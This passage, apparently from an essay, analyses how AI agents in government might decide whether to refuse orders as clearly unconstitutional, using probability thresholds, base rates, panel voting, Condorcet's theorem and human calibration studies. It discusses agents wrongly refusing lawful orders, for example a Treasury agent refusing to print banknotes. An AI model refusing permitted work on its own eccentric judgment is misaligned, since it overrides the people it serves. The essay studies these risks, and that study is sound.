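| Mistakes equally bad, urgent order | 100 | 100 | 40 | 50% | 40% | 60% |

When the two mistakes are equally bad, this is Chow's rule, a standard result in machine learning that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. In the table's top row, a 95% threshold makes sense even though the two mistakes are equally bad, because asking a lawyer has little downside. In the second row, wrongful compliance is worse, so the agent refers many more orders, but its threshold for refusing outright stays the same.

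This argument can fail when an order is urgent, because there may be no time to ask anyone. Lawfare gives the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target, endangering the people who rely on it. As $H$ rises, the band for referral narrows. When $H$ reaches $RC/(R+C)$, the band disappears and the agent can only comply or refuse.

Real lawyers also make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out when a junior AI agent should hand a task to a senior one. If no work on the task remains, the junior should hand it over only when its own chance of being right is below $q - \gamma/L$, where $q$ is the senior's reliability, $\gamma$ is the loss from handing over and $L$ is the loss from an error. If a government lawyer is right 90% of the time and $\gamma$ is a twentieth of $L$, the agent should act alone whenever it is more than 85% sure. By this formula,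 better models should refer less. But the formula leaves out the value of having an accountable person make the decision. It also treats $q$ as the same for every order. A lawyer who works for the official behind the order may be reliable on routine questions but much less reliable on the orders an agent most needs to stop.

A model will also have some threshold of its own if nobody sets one. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models everyday predictions to make, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate each prediction was likely to be. The models then chose whether to act on their answer or refer the decision to a human. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to do either when the likely accuracy was about 53%, while for GPT-5-nano that point was 91%. The researchers then trained another small model on worked examples of weighing the harm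 of a wrong action against the burden of a referral. It made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of task it hadn't trained on, as long as the prompt supplied the accuracy. When it had to estimate the accuracy itself, it chose correctly about 84% of the time. None of the tasks involved law, but the results suggest that developers can teach a model to apply a threshold, and that getting a reliable probability is harder.

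### When clear violations are rare

Most government orders concern things like payroll, permits and purchasing, so clearly unconstitutional ones are probably rare. Suppose an agency's AI agents receive a million orders, of which 100 are clearly unconstitutional. Their detector catches 95% of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly unconstitutional | 95 | 5 | 100 |
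| Lawful or arguable | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,095 | 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

If the agents refuse every flagged order, about 9% of their refusals are justified. For 95% of refusals to be justified, the detector could wrongly flag only five lawful or arguable orders in the million, or one in 200,000.

The same effect occurs with criminal evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a suspect has a 1% chance of being the murderer before any evidence comes in. A witness then places the suspect near the scene, and the suspect's blood type, which about 6% of people share, matches a stain. Together, these facts raise the chance of guilt to only about 22%.

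A well-calibrated agent would account for how rare real violations are. It would give a flagged order about a 9% probability of being a violation, far below the 95% threshold, and so would not refuse. The danger is an agent that ignores this rarity and judges each order by how bad it sounds. Such an agent would flag orders like Order C, which takes a family's house for a road.

The detector would still be useful for choosing which orders a lawyer should see. Reading 1,095 orders out of a million is manageable, and those orders would include 95 of the 100 violations.

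The share of bad orders can also change. If a government set out to break the constitution and one order in ten became clearly unconstitutional, the same detector would flag 95,000 bad orders and 900 others, so 99% of its refusals would be justified, a much higher share than under a law-abiding government. But to rely on the detector for this reason, an agent would have to decide that its own government had become lawless, which is a much larger judgment than whether one order is unconstitutional.

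Using such rates may also be unfair. In a well-known puzzle about evidence, 99 of 100 prisoners join in killing a guard, and nobody knows which one didn't. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people think this isn't enough to convict. Similarly, if courts had struck down 96% of one official's past orders, an agent with a 95% threshold could refuse the next one without reading it. An official's record seems a fair reason to examine an order more closely, but a refusal should be based on the order's content.

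### How many test cases a high threshold needs

A government that buys an agent with a 95% threshold will want proof that its refusals are as reliable as that. Suppose that the agent's true error rate is $e$ and that testers give it $n$ independent cases. The chance that it gets them all right is $(1-e)^n$. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect score is the solution to

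$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad e \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the agent makes no mistakes on $n$ cases, testers can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. They need about 60 cases without a mistake to show that the rate is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. If the agent makes one mistake, they need about 475 cases to show that the rate is below 1%. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one order in 200,000, testers would need about 600,000 lawful or arguable orders without a false alarm.

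Lawful orders are easy to collect in bulk, but clearly unconstitutional ones are scarce, so a tester who wants 300 of them will have to invent many. Invented violations may be more blatant than real ones, which come with a plausible legal memo. The cases must also be independent, because 300 versions of Order A, each closing a different newspaper, would mostly test the same point of law.

The accuracy of the answer key also limits the test. If the lawyers who wrote the key are wrong about one case in 50, the test can't confirm that an agent's error rate is 1%, and an agent with a perfect score has made the same mistakes they did.

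### What is the probability of?

An agent that reports "95%" might mean a 95% chance that the correct reading of the constitution forbids the order, which assumes that a correct reading exists. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority said that every statute has a "single, best meaning", while the dissenting justices thought that Congress's instructions sometimes don't settle the question. *Does the Law Ever Run Out?* (Capps, 2025) tentatively defends the view that the law requires one outcome in nearly all cases, and reports that most legal scholars reject it.

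If those scholars are right, some orders are neither constitutional nor unconstitutional until a court decides, but a model will still produce a probability for them. A probability of 50% could mean that the model hasn't found the answer or that no answer exists, and more research would help only in the first case. *Legal Indeterminacy* (Lawson, 1996) defines indeterminacy as a lack of *knowable* answers, which covers both cases. That definition is probably more useful for an agent that has to act the same day. The dispute matters little for Order A, because even the scholars who think the law can lack an answer claim this only for a significant range of cases.

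*The Uncertain Judge* (Cox 2023) describes a judge who knows all the facts, laws and theories but is still unsure which theory of deciding cases is right. A probability that the order is unconstitutional has to include that doubt too, so it depends partly on how much weight the model gives to originalism and its rivals. *Super Dicta* (Cox 2025) adds that a legal standard based on a judge's uncertainty would depend on facts about the judge. An AI's standard would likewise depend on its software, so a routine update could move Order B from arguable to clearly unconstitutional.

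The number could instead mean the share of well-informed lawyers who would call the order unconstitutional. Surveys can measure that, at least for sample orders. If a model is almost certain that 60% of lawyers would call Order B unconstitutional, it should compare 60% with the threshold, not its own level of certainty.

The probability could instead be a forecast of a court ruling, but courts dismiss many cases for reasons unrelated to whether the order was constitutional. O'Keefe's blog post therefore has the Counselor imagine an idealised dispute in which everyone knows the relevant facts, both sides have equally good lawyers, and jurisdiction doesn't matter. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an agent must not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon. They compare this to the "Erie guess", in which a federal judge predicts how a state's highest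 court would rule on state law. It would be improper to base that prediction on a justice being easy to bribe.

These limits are sensible, but they make the forecasts harder to check, because there are no rulings by an idealised court to compare them with. A developer can test an agent's forecasts of real courts' rulings and hope that the skill carries over to idealised ones.

### Confident but unorthodox readings

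A model may be very confident in a reading that almost no lawyer accepts. The Constitution gives Congress the power to "coin Money", and a few originalists have argued that this rules out paper money. If an agent at the Treasury became 97% sure that they were right, it would refuse to print banknotes. A higher threshold wouldn't necessarily help, since the agent might be 99.9% sure. Even a model that is well calibrated over thousands of ordinary questions can be badly wrong on a few strange ones.

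The objection is strongest if the probability is about which reading of the Constitution is correct. An agent that predicted rulings instead would know that no court will abolish paper money. But O'Keefe and colleagues worry that tying agents to rulings could give single judges too much power. If every AI agent in government followed the latest ruling, one trial judge with eccentric views could change how they all act at once. They suggest that panels of randomly chosen trial judges hear disputes about the law governing such agents first.

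Another reply is that if nearly every lawyer rejects the agent's conclusion, the agent should assume it has probably made a mistake, even if it can't find one. Suppose the agent was right one time in 20 when it disagreed with almost the whole profession. Its confidence in the next such conclusion should then be about 5%, however good the argument looks. The drawback is that the agent would repeat the profession's errors. In 1896 the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains by seven votes to one, and an agent that deferred to legal opinion at the time would have enforced segregation.

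Developers could also let an AI refer an order for review, but never refuse it, because of an unorthodox reading. The Treasury agent would send its argument to a lawyer and keep printing. The referral does little harm if the reading is wrong, and it gives someone a chance to notice if the reading is right.

A developer who makes an agent doubt its unusual reasons for refusing an order should make it doubt its unusual reasons for complying as well. A model could be just as confident in an eccentric theory that permits an order, for example that a president's emergency powers include closing newspapers. That mistake is harder to notice because the agent does what it was told. O'Keefe and colleagues want some way to tell whether an agent has made a good-faith effort to interpret the law or is only rationalising.

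## Theory: taking agreement as the sign of clarity

A model that is confident in an eccentric theory of presidential power won't find its mistake by checking its own confidence, but another reader might notice it. The consensus test therefore counts how many readers reach the same conclusion. Members of Congress have proposed similar tests for judges since 1823, mostly in response to decisions they disliked.

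### Requiring more than a majority

In 1923 Senator William Borah of Idaho introduced a bill to stop the Supreme Court from striking down an act of Congress unless seven justices agreed. The Court had recently struck down federal laws on important matters such as child labour by five votes to four. Borah argued, much as Spitzer does, that four learned dissenters surely amounted to a reasonable doubt, so the Court was breaking its own rule.

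In *Thayerian Deference to Congress and Supreme Court Supermajority Rule* (2003), Caminker returned to Borah's bill after another run of close votes. Between 1995 and 2002 the Court struck down parts of federal statutes in 33 cases, 16 of them by five to four. Caminker explores the idea without endorsing it, and compares two ways of making a court respect a legislature's judgment. Under the clear-mistake rule, each justice decides privately how much benefit of the doubt to give. Under a supermajority rule, the justices can vote on whether they think the statute is constitutional, but a bare majority isn't enough to strike it down. Criminal trials use both methods, since each juror must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt and all or nearly all jurors must agree.

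Caminker thinks Borah's bill makes more sense than his argument that dissent proves doubt. Five justices can be sure of their view even though four colleagues disagree. The four may also have voted as they did for other reasons. A justice who follows Thayer will vote to uphold a statute that he thinks is probably unconstitutional, so that vote doesn't show that the challenge was weak. And if dissent does create doubt, it is odd to count only the views of sitting justices, because lower-court judges, scholars and retired justices can have reasonable views too. But a voting rule can make a court more deferential whether or not dissent proves doubt.

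Borah apparently never explained in public why the number should be seven. Other proposals for a nine-member court have ranged from six to nine, and their sponsors had no theory for which number was right. Caminker replies that judges who speak of "clear" mistakes haven't explained their standard either, and that a number at least stays the same from case to case.

Gersen and Vermeule (2007), in *Chevron as a Voting Rule*, go further and argue that deference works better when it is built into the voting rule than when each judge tries to defer. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Loper Bright* in 2024, courts accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Gersen and Vermeule propose that each judge ask only which reading is best. The agency would lose only if a supermajority voted against it, such as six of nine justices or all three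 judges on an appeals panel.

They object to the usual approach mainly because "clear" means different things to different judges. A judge who has settled on the best answer may also find it hard to see the second-best answer as reasonable. Vague standards also leave room for political bias, whereas counting the votes of a politically mixed panel partly cancels out its members' biases.

A developer could copy this design by having nine models classify an order as constitutional or unconstitutional, without using the word "clearly" in the prompt. The agent would refuse the order only if at least eight models classified it as unconstitutional. Nobody would have to define clarity for a machine, and it wouldn't matter much if one model's rating of its own certainty was inaccurate.

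Stephenson, in *The Costs of Voting Rule Chevron*, doubts that judges find it easier to pick the best answer than to see that a question is close. A referee for a scientific journal can often tell that a paper's conclusion is plausible without knowing whether it is correct. He also objects that a voting rule changes which cases get deference, even if the total amount of deference stays the same. His example is a three-judge panel, which the table adapts to three AI models.

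| What the three models think of the order | Each judges whether it is clearly unconstitutional; majority decides | Each judges whether it is unconstitutional; all three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two think it obviously unconstitutional, one thinks it lawful | Refuse | Don't refuse |
| All three think it probably unconstitutional but arguable | Don't refuse | Refuse |

In the bottom row, the voting rule leads the agent to refuse an order that every model considers arguable. Each model thinks the order is slightly more likely than not to be unconstitutional, but the vote count ignores how slight that margin is. Order B, the analysis of phone location data bought from brokers, could easily produce this result. Gersen and Vermeule accept that their rule shifts deference in this way and think the shift fits the reasons for *Chevron*, but it fits badly with a rule that is supposed to leave arguable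 orders to the courts.

A developer could fix this by asking each model whether the order is *clearly* unconstitutional and requiring a supermajority to answer yes. The agent would then refuse neither order in the table. That prevents the wrongful refusal in the bottom row, but the agent would carry out an order that two of the three models consider clearly unconstitutional.

### Courts that have tried it

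Rivera León (2024), in *Supermajorities in Constitutional Courts*, studied twelve rules of this kind, whose success varied widely. From 1912, Ohio required the votes of six of seven judges to strike down a statute, unless an appeals court had already done so. The judges resented the rule from the start. In one case, two judges voted to strike down provisions they thought valid, to avoid the rule's effect. In another, a bare majority declared a provision "null and void" but was careful not to call it unconstitutional. The exception for appeals court rulings also meant that a statute could be valid in one district and void in the next. Ohio repealed the rule in 1968.

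Since 1919 North Dakota has required the votes of four of its five supreme court justices to strike down a statute, with little trouble. In 2014 three justices thought a ban on abortion after a detectable heartbeat violated the federal Constitution, as the U.S. Supreme Court then interpreted it. Another thought the ban was valid, and the fifth thought nobody had properly raised the federal question. The ban therefore survived in the state court, and a federal court then struck it down. One of the two justices whose votes saved the ban had expressed no view on whether it violated the federal Constitution, which supports Caminker's warning about reading doubt into a vote count.

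Rivera León also calculated the share of decisions under each rule in which the rule saved a law that would otherwise have been struck down.

| Court | Votes needed | Years | Decisions | Share in which the rule saved a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | 5 of 7 | 1992–2022 | 260 | 0.8% |
| North Dakota | 4 of 5 | 1992–2022 | 144 | 2.8% |
| Ohio | 6 of 7 | 1920–1936 | 189 | 5.2% |
| Mexico | 8 of 11 | 1995–2022 | 1,357 | 10.1% |
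| Peru | 6 of 7 | 1996–1998 | 17 | 17.6% |

Many of the decisions involved laws that were in no danger of being struck down, so the figures understate how much the rules matter in close cases. Even so, the rules in Nebraska and North Dakota clearly haven't stopped judges from enforcing their state constitutions.

The Peruvian rule dates from the presidency of Alberto Fujimori. Some members of the constitutional court tried to get round it to stop Fujimori from standing for re-election, and three of them were impeached. Governments in Poland and Georgia introduced supermajority rules in 2015 and 2016, and both countries' constitutional courts struck them down. Rivera León describes the Polish rule as a weapon against an independent court.

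An AI panel would be easier to disable than a court. An official who could change its settings might raise the required vote from eight models to nine, or replace two of the models with ones that never object. In many of the courts Rivera León studied, each absent judge makes it harder to strike down a law, because the number of votes needed stays the same. An AI panel would need a rule for what happens when a model is offline or declines to answer.

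### Should a dissent make a confident reader doubt?

A voting rule lets each judge decide without considering how the others vote. In *The Votes of Other Judges*, Posner and Vermeule (2016) argue that judges should not ignore their colleagues' votes when deciding whether a text is clear, because those votes are evidence about the text. On their view, a judge who finds a text clear should take into account that four capable colleagues read it the other way.

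A colleague's disagreement can greatly reduce a judge's confidence. Suppose a judge is 95% sure, which means the odds of being right are 19 to one. A colleague who is right 80% of the time, or four times for every mistake, studies the question independently and disagrees. The judge should divide the odds by four, which lowers confidence to 83%. A second such dissent lowers it to 54%.

Caminker admits finding it hard to be "perfectly sure" when respected people disagree, but sometimes remains confident after thinking it over. Staying confident can be reasonable if a judge knows that those who disagree have missed a case or are following a party line. In *Stringer v. Black* (1992), the Supreme Court considered a similar question, whether reasonable judges could differ about what precedent required, and held that actual disagreement among courts is relevant but doesn't settle the matter.

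How much a dissent should count also depends on what "clear" means. If it means that one reader is certain after study, a dissent is only evidence, and a good enough argument can outweigh it. If it means that other competent readers would agree, which Re calls predictability, four competent and sincere dissents make the text unclear, however good the judge's own argument is.

If judges respond to each other by all moving towards the apparent majority, nine votes may contain little more information than the first speaker's vote. A developer can prevent this in an AI panel by recording each model's answer before showing it the other models' answers.

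### Agreement between interpretive methods

A single model can also apply several methods of interpretation to the same order. Suppose it considers five methods and estimates how likely Order B is to be unconstitutional if each one is the right way to read the Constitution. It gets 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the five methods are equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the average, 0.56. More generally, if $w_i$ is the probability that method $i$ is the right one and $p_i$ is the estimate under that method, then

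$$P = \sum_i w_i\,p_i, \quad\text{where}\quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The alternative is to require near-unanimity, for example by using the lowest of the five estimates. The invented figures below illustrate how the two approaches differ.

| Order | Estimates under five methods | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order A (closing a newspaper) | 0.99 for all five | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Order B (bought location data) | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.2 |
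| An order with one dissenting method | 0.99 for four, 0.3 for one | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| An order with no dissent and no certainty | 0.85 for all five | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The third and fourth orders have the same average, although one school of interpretation considers the third probably lawful and no school thinks that of the fourth. The average is the right figure for estimating how likely an order is to be unconstitutional. The lowest figure is a better guide to Thayer's question, which was whether a rational reader could think the order valid.

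With a 95% threshold, the agent would not refuse the third order under either approach. But the average is below the threshold only because the dissenting method has a fifth of the weight. If its weight were 5%, the average would rise to about 0.96 and the agent would refuse, so whoever sets the weights decides which schools' objections can prevent a refusal.

The result also depends on how someone divides up the methods. Originalism, for instance, comes in several varieties. If a developer split the method that gives Order B a 0.2 into three varieties with the same estimate, and weighted all seven methods equally, the average would fall from 0.56 to 0.46 without any new legal argument. An agency that bought the system or the official whose orders it screens could do the same. The official has the strongest motive, which is a good reason not to let that person control the list of methods.

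Requiring unanimity makes the weights irrelevant, but it means that any one method on the list can prevent an order from counting as clearly unconstitutional. Order A might score 0.1 under a theory on which emergency powers include closing newspapers, and including that theory would be enough to rule Order A out. A developer could instead accept agreement among all but one of the methods, or include only methods that judges on higher courts have used. The second option makes the list depend on which methods judges currently favour. A list drawn up in 1960 might well have left out originalism, which became an organised movement only later and now has several followers on the Supreme Court.

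Cox's *The Uncertain Judge* draws on a debate among moral philosophers about how to act without knowing which theory is right. The simplest answer is to follow the theory that seems most likely. But suppose a judge gives one interpretive method a 30% chance of being right and divides the other 70% among four rivals. If the favourite allows an order and all the rivals forbid it, a judge who follows the favourite is probably wrong. Another answer is to weigh each theory by its probability and by how serious a mistake would be if it were right, but this requires a common scale of seriousness, which originalists and their opponents don't have.

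If all the methods agree, nobody needs to solve this problem. Sunstein (1995) called results that people accept without agreeing on the reasons "incompletely theorized agreements", and the answer to Order A is one of them. Agreement among methods protects against choosing the wrong method, but gives little protection against a model that applies all five badly. It also doesn't confirm an answer in the way that a second witness confirms the first. If originalism is the right method, the result of a purposive reading is irrelevant, so it can't confirm the originalist answer.

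### Condorcet's jury theorem

Using several models might catch that kind of mistake. The case for doing so rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for an odd number of voters who choose between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they make their mistakes independently, then a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. For $n$ voters who are each right with probability $p$, the probability of a correct majority is

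$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With nine voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse. Models that are good at law in general could still be right less than half the time on one type of order. If most of them treat taking a family's house for a road as an abuse, a bigger panel will be more likely to refuse Order C by mistake.

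The theorem's assumptions also give the probability that a particular majority is right. If the two answers start out equally likely and the majority wins by $m$ votes, the odds that it is right are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m}.$$

| Vote among nine independent voters, each right 70% of the time | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 5–4 | 70% |
| 6–3 | 93% |
| 7–2 | 99% |
| 9–0 | 99.95% |

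A five-to-four vote is therefore no stronger evidence than one voter's opinion. A 95% threshold would require seven votes, which is a possible justification for Borah's number, though a weak one. If the voters are right 60% of the time, a seven-to-two vote makes it only 88% likely that the order is unconstitutional. If only one order in 100 is unconstitutional, the same vote from the voters in the table makes it 41% likely.

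Demanding unanimity has a different problem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that larger panels look more divided even as their majorities become more reliable. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers are on each side about 61% of the time. Those splits come from random mistakes and don't show that the question is arguable.

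Suppose nine independent models each recognise a clearly unconstitutional order 95% of the time. All nine will recognise it only 63% of the time, so an agent that required unanimity before refusing would carry out more than a third of the clear violations it received. If the agent allowed one dissent, it would refuse 93% of them. Asking the dissenting model again might help separate a slip from a real disagreement, since a slip is less likely to recur.

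### How many votes is a panel worth?

These calculations assume independent mistakes, and *Bridging Dependence* warns that correlated errors can erode or even reverse the advantage of a majority. The usual way to measure the loss is to work out how many independent votes a panel is worth. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. If $n$ voters are each right with probability $p$, and $r$ is the correlation between any two of their votes, the share of correct votes has variance

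$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

Independent voters would have a variance of $p(1-p)$ divided by their number. The panel therefore varies as much as a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

| Correlation $r$ | Nine models are worth | A hundred models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

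A panel of any size is worth at most $1/r$ independent votes, so models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth at most two. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine models were worth about two votes on tasks outside law.

Correlation here means the tendency of models to be wrong on the same questions, which is different from how often they agree. Two models that are each right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, still agree on about 90% of questions. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then when one is wrong, the other is wrong 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent.

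*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number to estimate how often the majority is right:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If nine models are each right 70% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the majority's accuracy from about 90% to about 72%, which is barely better than one model alone. The approximation is rough for so few effective votes, but the loss is clearly large.

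*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes what happens when errors are averaged. An agent that refuses only when its panel is unanimous needs to know instead how often a unanimous panel is wrong, which depends on how the errors come to be correlated. Suppose nine models are each right 90% of the time. On half of all questions they use the same reasoning, so they are all right or all wrong, and on the other half their mistakes are independent. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5, and a unanimous panel is wrong about 7% of the time. If their mistakes were always independent, a unanimous panel would be wrong about one time in 390 million.

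A government that wants a more reliable panel should therefore look for members that make different mistakes. Two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth slightly more than nine whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Models from different developers may help, and a human lawyer may help more, though lawyers who trained at the same schools and work for the same official also make correlated errors.

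Even very different models will make the same mistake if someone gives them all the same false facts. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example of a forged doctor's note, nine models could read the note and agree that the prison may stop the prisoner's medicine. Asking a tenth model wouldn't help, but calling the doctor could reveal the forgery.

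## Surveys and court records: how well people judge clarity

An official who decides alone whether an order is clearly unconstitutional has to guess how other lawyers would read it, and so does an AI agent with no panel to consult. Researchers have measured how well people make this kind of guess, mostly with statutes and insurance contracts. The results give a human baseline for testing an AI and show how far to trust the people who would decide the test's correct answers.

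### Policy preferences

Ambiguity, like clarity in Re's account, can mean either one reader's doubt or disagreement among readers. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, asked nearly 1,000 law students about both. When students gave their own opinion, those with strong views about who should win the case were much less likely to find the statute ambiguous. Students' policy views made much less difference when they were asked whether an ordinary reader would find it ambiguous.

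*Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), by the same researchers, asked more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester, to interpret disputed statutes from real Supreme Court cases. In one case a drug dealer had offered a gun in exchange for cocaine, and the question was whether he had "used" a firearm. Students rated which side they wanted to win, on a four-point scale from strongly for the defendant to strongly for the government. They were told to set that preference aside and rate, on another four-point scale, which side had the better reading. Some judged the ordinary meaning of the text for themselves, some what its drafters intended, and some which reading ordinary readers of English would choose.

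The table, calculated from the study's regression results, shows how far a student's reading moved for each one-step change in preference. Zero would mean that preferences made no difference.

| Case | Own view of ordinary meaning | Drafters' intent | What ordinary readers would think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun offered for drugs | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Under-age performer in a film | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
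| False statement to an agency | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Lawyers' fees | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| All four | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The effect is clearest in the film case. A man had sold a pornographic video and said he didn't know that a performer was under 18, so the two sides disputed whether the statute's word "knowingly" covered her age. Among students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85% thought the government's reading was better, compared with 11% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When students were asked about ordinary readers instead, the figures were 37% and 40%.

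Removing the bias didn't make the statute clear, since only about 60% of students in each preference group thought that ordinary readers would side with the defendant. It also didn't always lead students to the answer a court gave. In the gun case, most students thought that ordinary readers would side with the defendant, but the Supreme Court had ruled 6–3 for the government.

Students' predictions of how a court would rule in some of the cases also followed their preferences. Farnsworth and colleagues suspect that people imagine judges and legislators as sensible, and therefore as sharing their own views, but don't idealise ordinary readers in the same way. This weakens court prediction as a test, at least when the forecasters are first-year students.

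The study didn't assign preferences to students, so a student who read a statute as favouring the government may then have come to want the government to win. Preferences would then match students' own readings more closely than their guesses about other people, even if preferences didn't bias anyone. The gap between the columns may therefore overstate how much changing the question helps.

### Overestimating agreement

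Even a reader with no stake in the outcome may overestimate how many people agree with them, a tendency psychologists call false consensus bias. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) tested for this bias in 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park and 64 state and federal judges at a conference.

Each participant read about one insurance claim. In the first scenario, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the second, a ski lodge's builders set off an explosion that shook a neighbour's house, and the question was whether "earth movement" had damaged it. Participants answered yes, no or can't decide, and then estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. These are the judges' results:

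| Scenario | Answer | Judges | Share of judges | Average estimate of agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | No | 20 | 61% | 69% |
| Pollution | Can't decide | 9 | 27% | 77% |
| Pollution | Yes | 4 | 12% | 70% |
| Earth movement | No | 22 | 71% | 73% |
| Earth movement | Yes | 7 | 23% | 71% |
| Earth movement | Can't decide | 2 | 6% | 79% |

On average the judges overestimated agreement by 26 percentage points in the first scenario and 15 in the second. The people in the park overestimated it by 19 and 24 points, so legal experience gave no consistent advantage.

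More worryingly, the estimates hardly varied with the judge's answer. The 12% of judges who said yes to the first question expected about as much agreement as judges in the majority did. A judge's estimate was therefore almost no guide to whether other judges agreed. Some of the groups are tiny, and two insurance cases are a narrow base for conclusions about constitutional law, but the pattern is the same in both cases.

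To explain the disagreement, Solan and colleagues cite an older experiment on the word "lie", by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. All 67 participants agreed that a person had lied if he knowingly said something false in order to deceive. In another story, a man calls in sick to watch a match, and then turns out to be really ill. Of the participants, 57% thought he had lied, 31% thought he hadn't, and the rest couldn't decide. People agree about a word's central cases, where every usual feature is present, and disagree when some are missing.

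The Fourth Amendment's word "search" probably works the same way. Police going through a desk is a central case, while buying location data, as in Order B, has only some of the usual features of a search.

A larger replication by Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, recruited 1,380 people in the United States online. Participants read short insurance disputes built from 46 scenarios, each in three versions: one the researchers expected most people to see as covered, one they expected most to see as not covered, and one they thought was open to dispute. In one scenario, a policy covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". Wind that damages a roof directly should count, but it is less obvious whether the policy covers damage from waves that the wind drives into the house.

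On the disputed versions, participants overestimated agreement by an average of 15 points. Their estimates rose only slightly as actual agreement rose, and they slightly underestimated agreement on some questions where nearly everyone agreed. The bias is therefore mainly a failure to distinguish settled questions from disputed ones, a distinction that a test of clarity has to make.

Warning people about false consensus bias doesn't seem to prevent it. In an experiment that Solan and colleagues describe, psychologists told students about the bias before asking for their estimates, and the students still showed it.

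### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

Lawyers preparing for trial have better reasons to be realistic than the people in these surveys, who lost nothing by being wrong. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked lawyers across the United States to choose a case due for trial within six to twelve months, state the least they would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving that or better. The researchers later compared 481 of these forecasts with the outcomes.

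The average forecast was 64%, but the lawyers achieved their goals in 57% of cases. The gap is small because errors at the two ends of the scale partly cancel out. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less were underconfident. Their forecasts averaged 27%, but 48% of them succeeded. Forecasts between 46% and 65% were fairly accurate, and lawyers who gave higher forecasts were overconfident. According to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, those who were 86% to 100% confident succeeded only 70% of the time.

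An AI that was right 80% of the time when it claimed to be 95% sure would be better calibrated than these lawyers, but it would still be unfit to refuse orders under a 95% threshold.

Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than newer ones. One reason may be that lawyers remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. In the follow-up interviews, 66% said they had achieved their original goal, although only 57% had, and two-thirds of those who had fallen short were pleased with the result. A government that relies on human reviewers should have them write down their forecasts before the outcome is known.

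Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also tried a remedy that had worked for general knowledge questions, asking 212 of the lawyers to think of reasons why they might fail before giving a probability. The average forecast was 64% with or without this step, and lawyers who gave high probabilities were still overconfident. Telling a reviewer, or a model, to "consider the other side" may therefore not fix its overconfidence.

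These forecasts are an imperfect guide to judgments about the constitution. Most of the cases settled, and the outcomes depended on witnesses, juries and clients as well as on law. The researchers also lost touch with many participants or ran out of time before their trials, so only 56% of the 859 lawyers who completed the first survey completed the second.

Lawyers also represent one side, and they usually have some choice about which. Spamann (2024) notes that this choice makes it hard to tell whether working for a client makes lawyers optimistic or optimistic lawyers take the case. Experiments point to the first explanation, because students assigned at random to one side of a dispute tended to overestimate the strength of that side's case. A government lawyer who reviews an order for the official who issued it is in a similar position, and an AI agent may be too if its instructions describe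 it as that official's assistant.

### What state courts did from 1880 to 1884

Court records show what judges do when a finding of clarity decides a real case. Sanders (2026), in *Reasonable Doubt About James Bradley Thayer*, counted how often state high courts used the reasonable-doubt standard shortly before Thayer praised it. He chose Arkansas, California, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa and Missouri because their courts had used the standard before 1880 and again by 1884, so the sample should favour Thayer. In these states he found 150 opinions on whether a law was constitutional.

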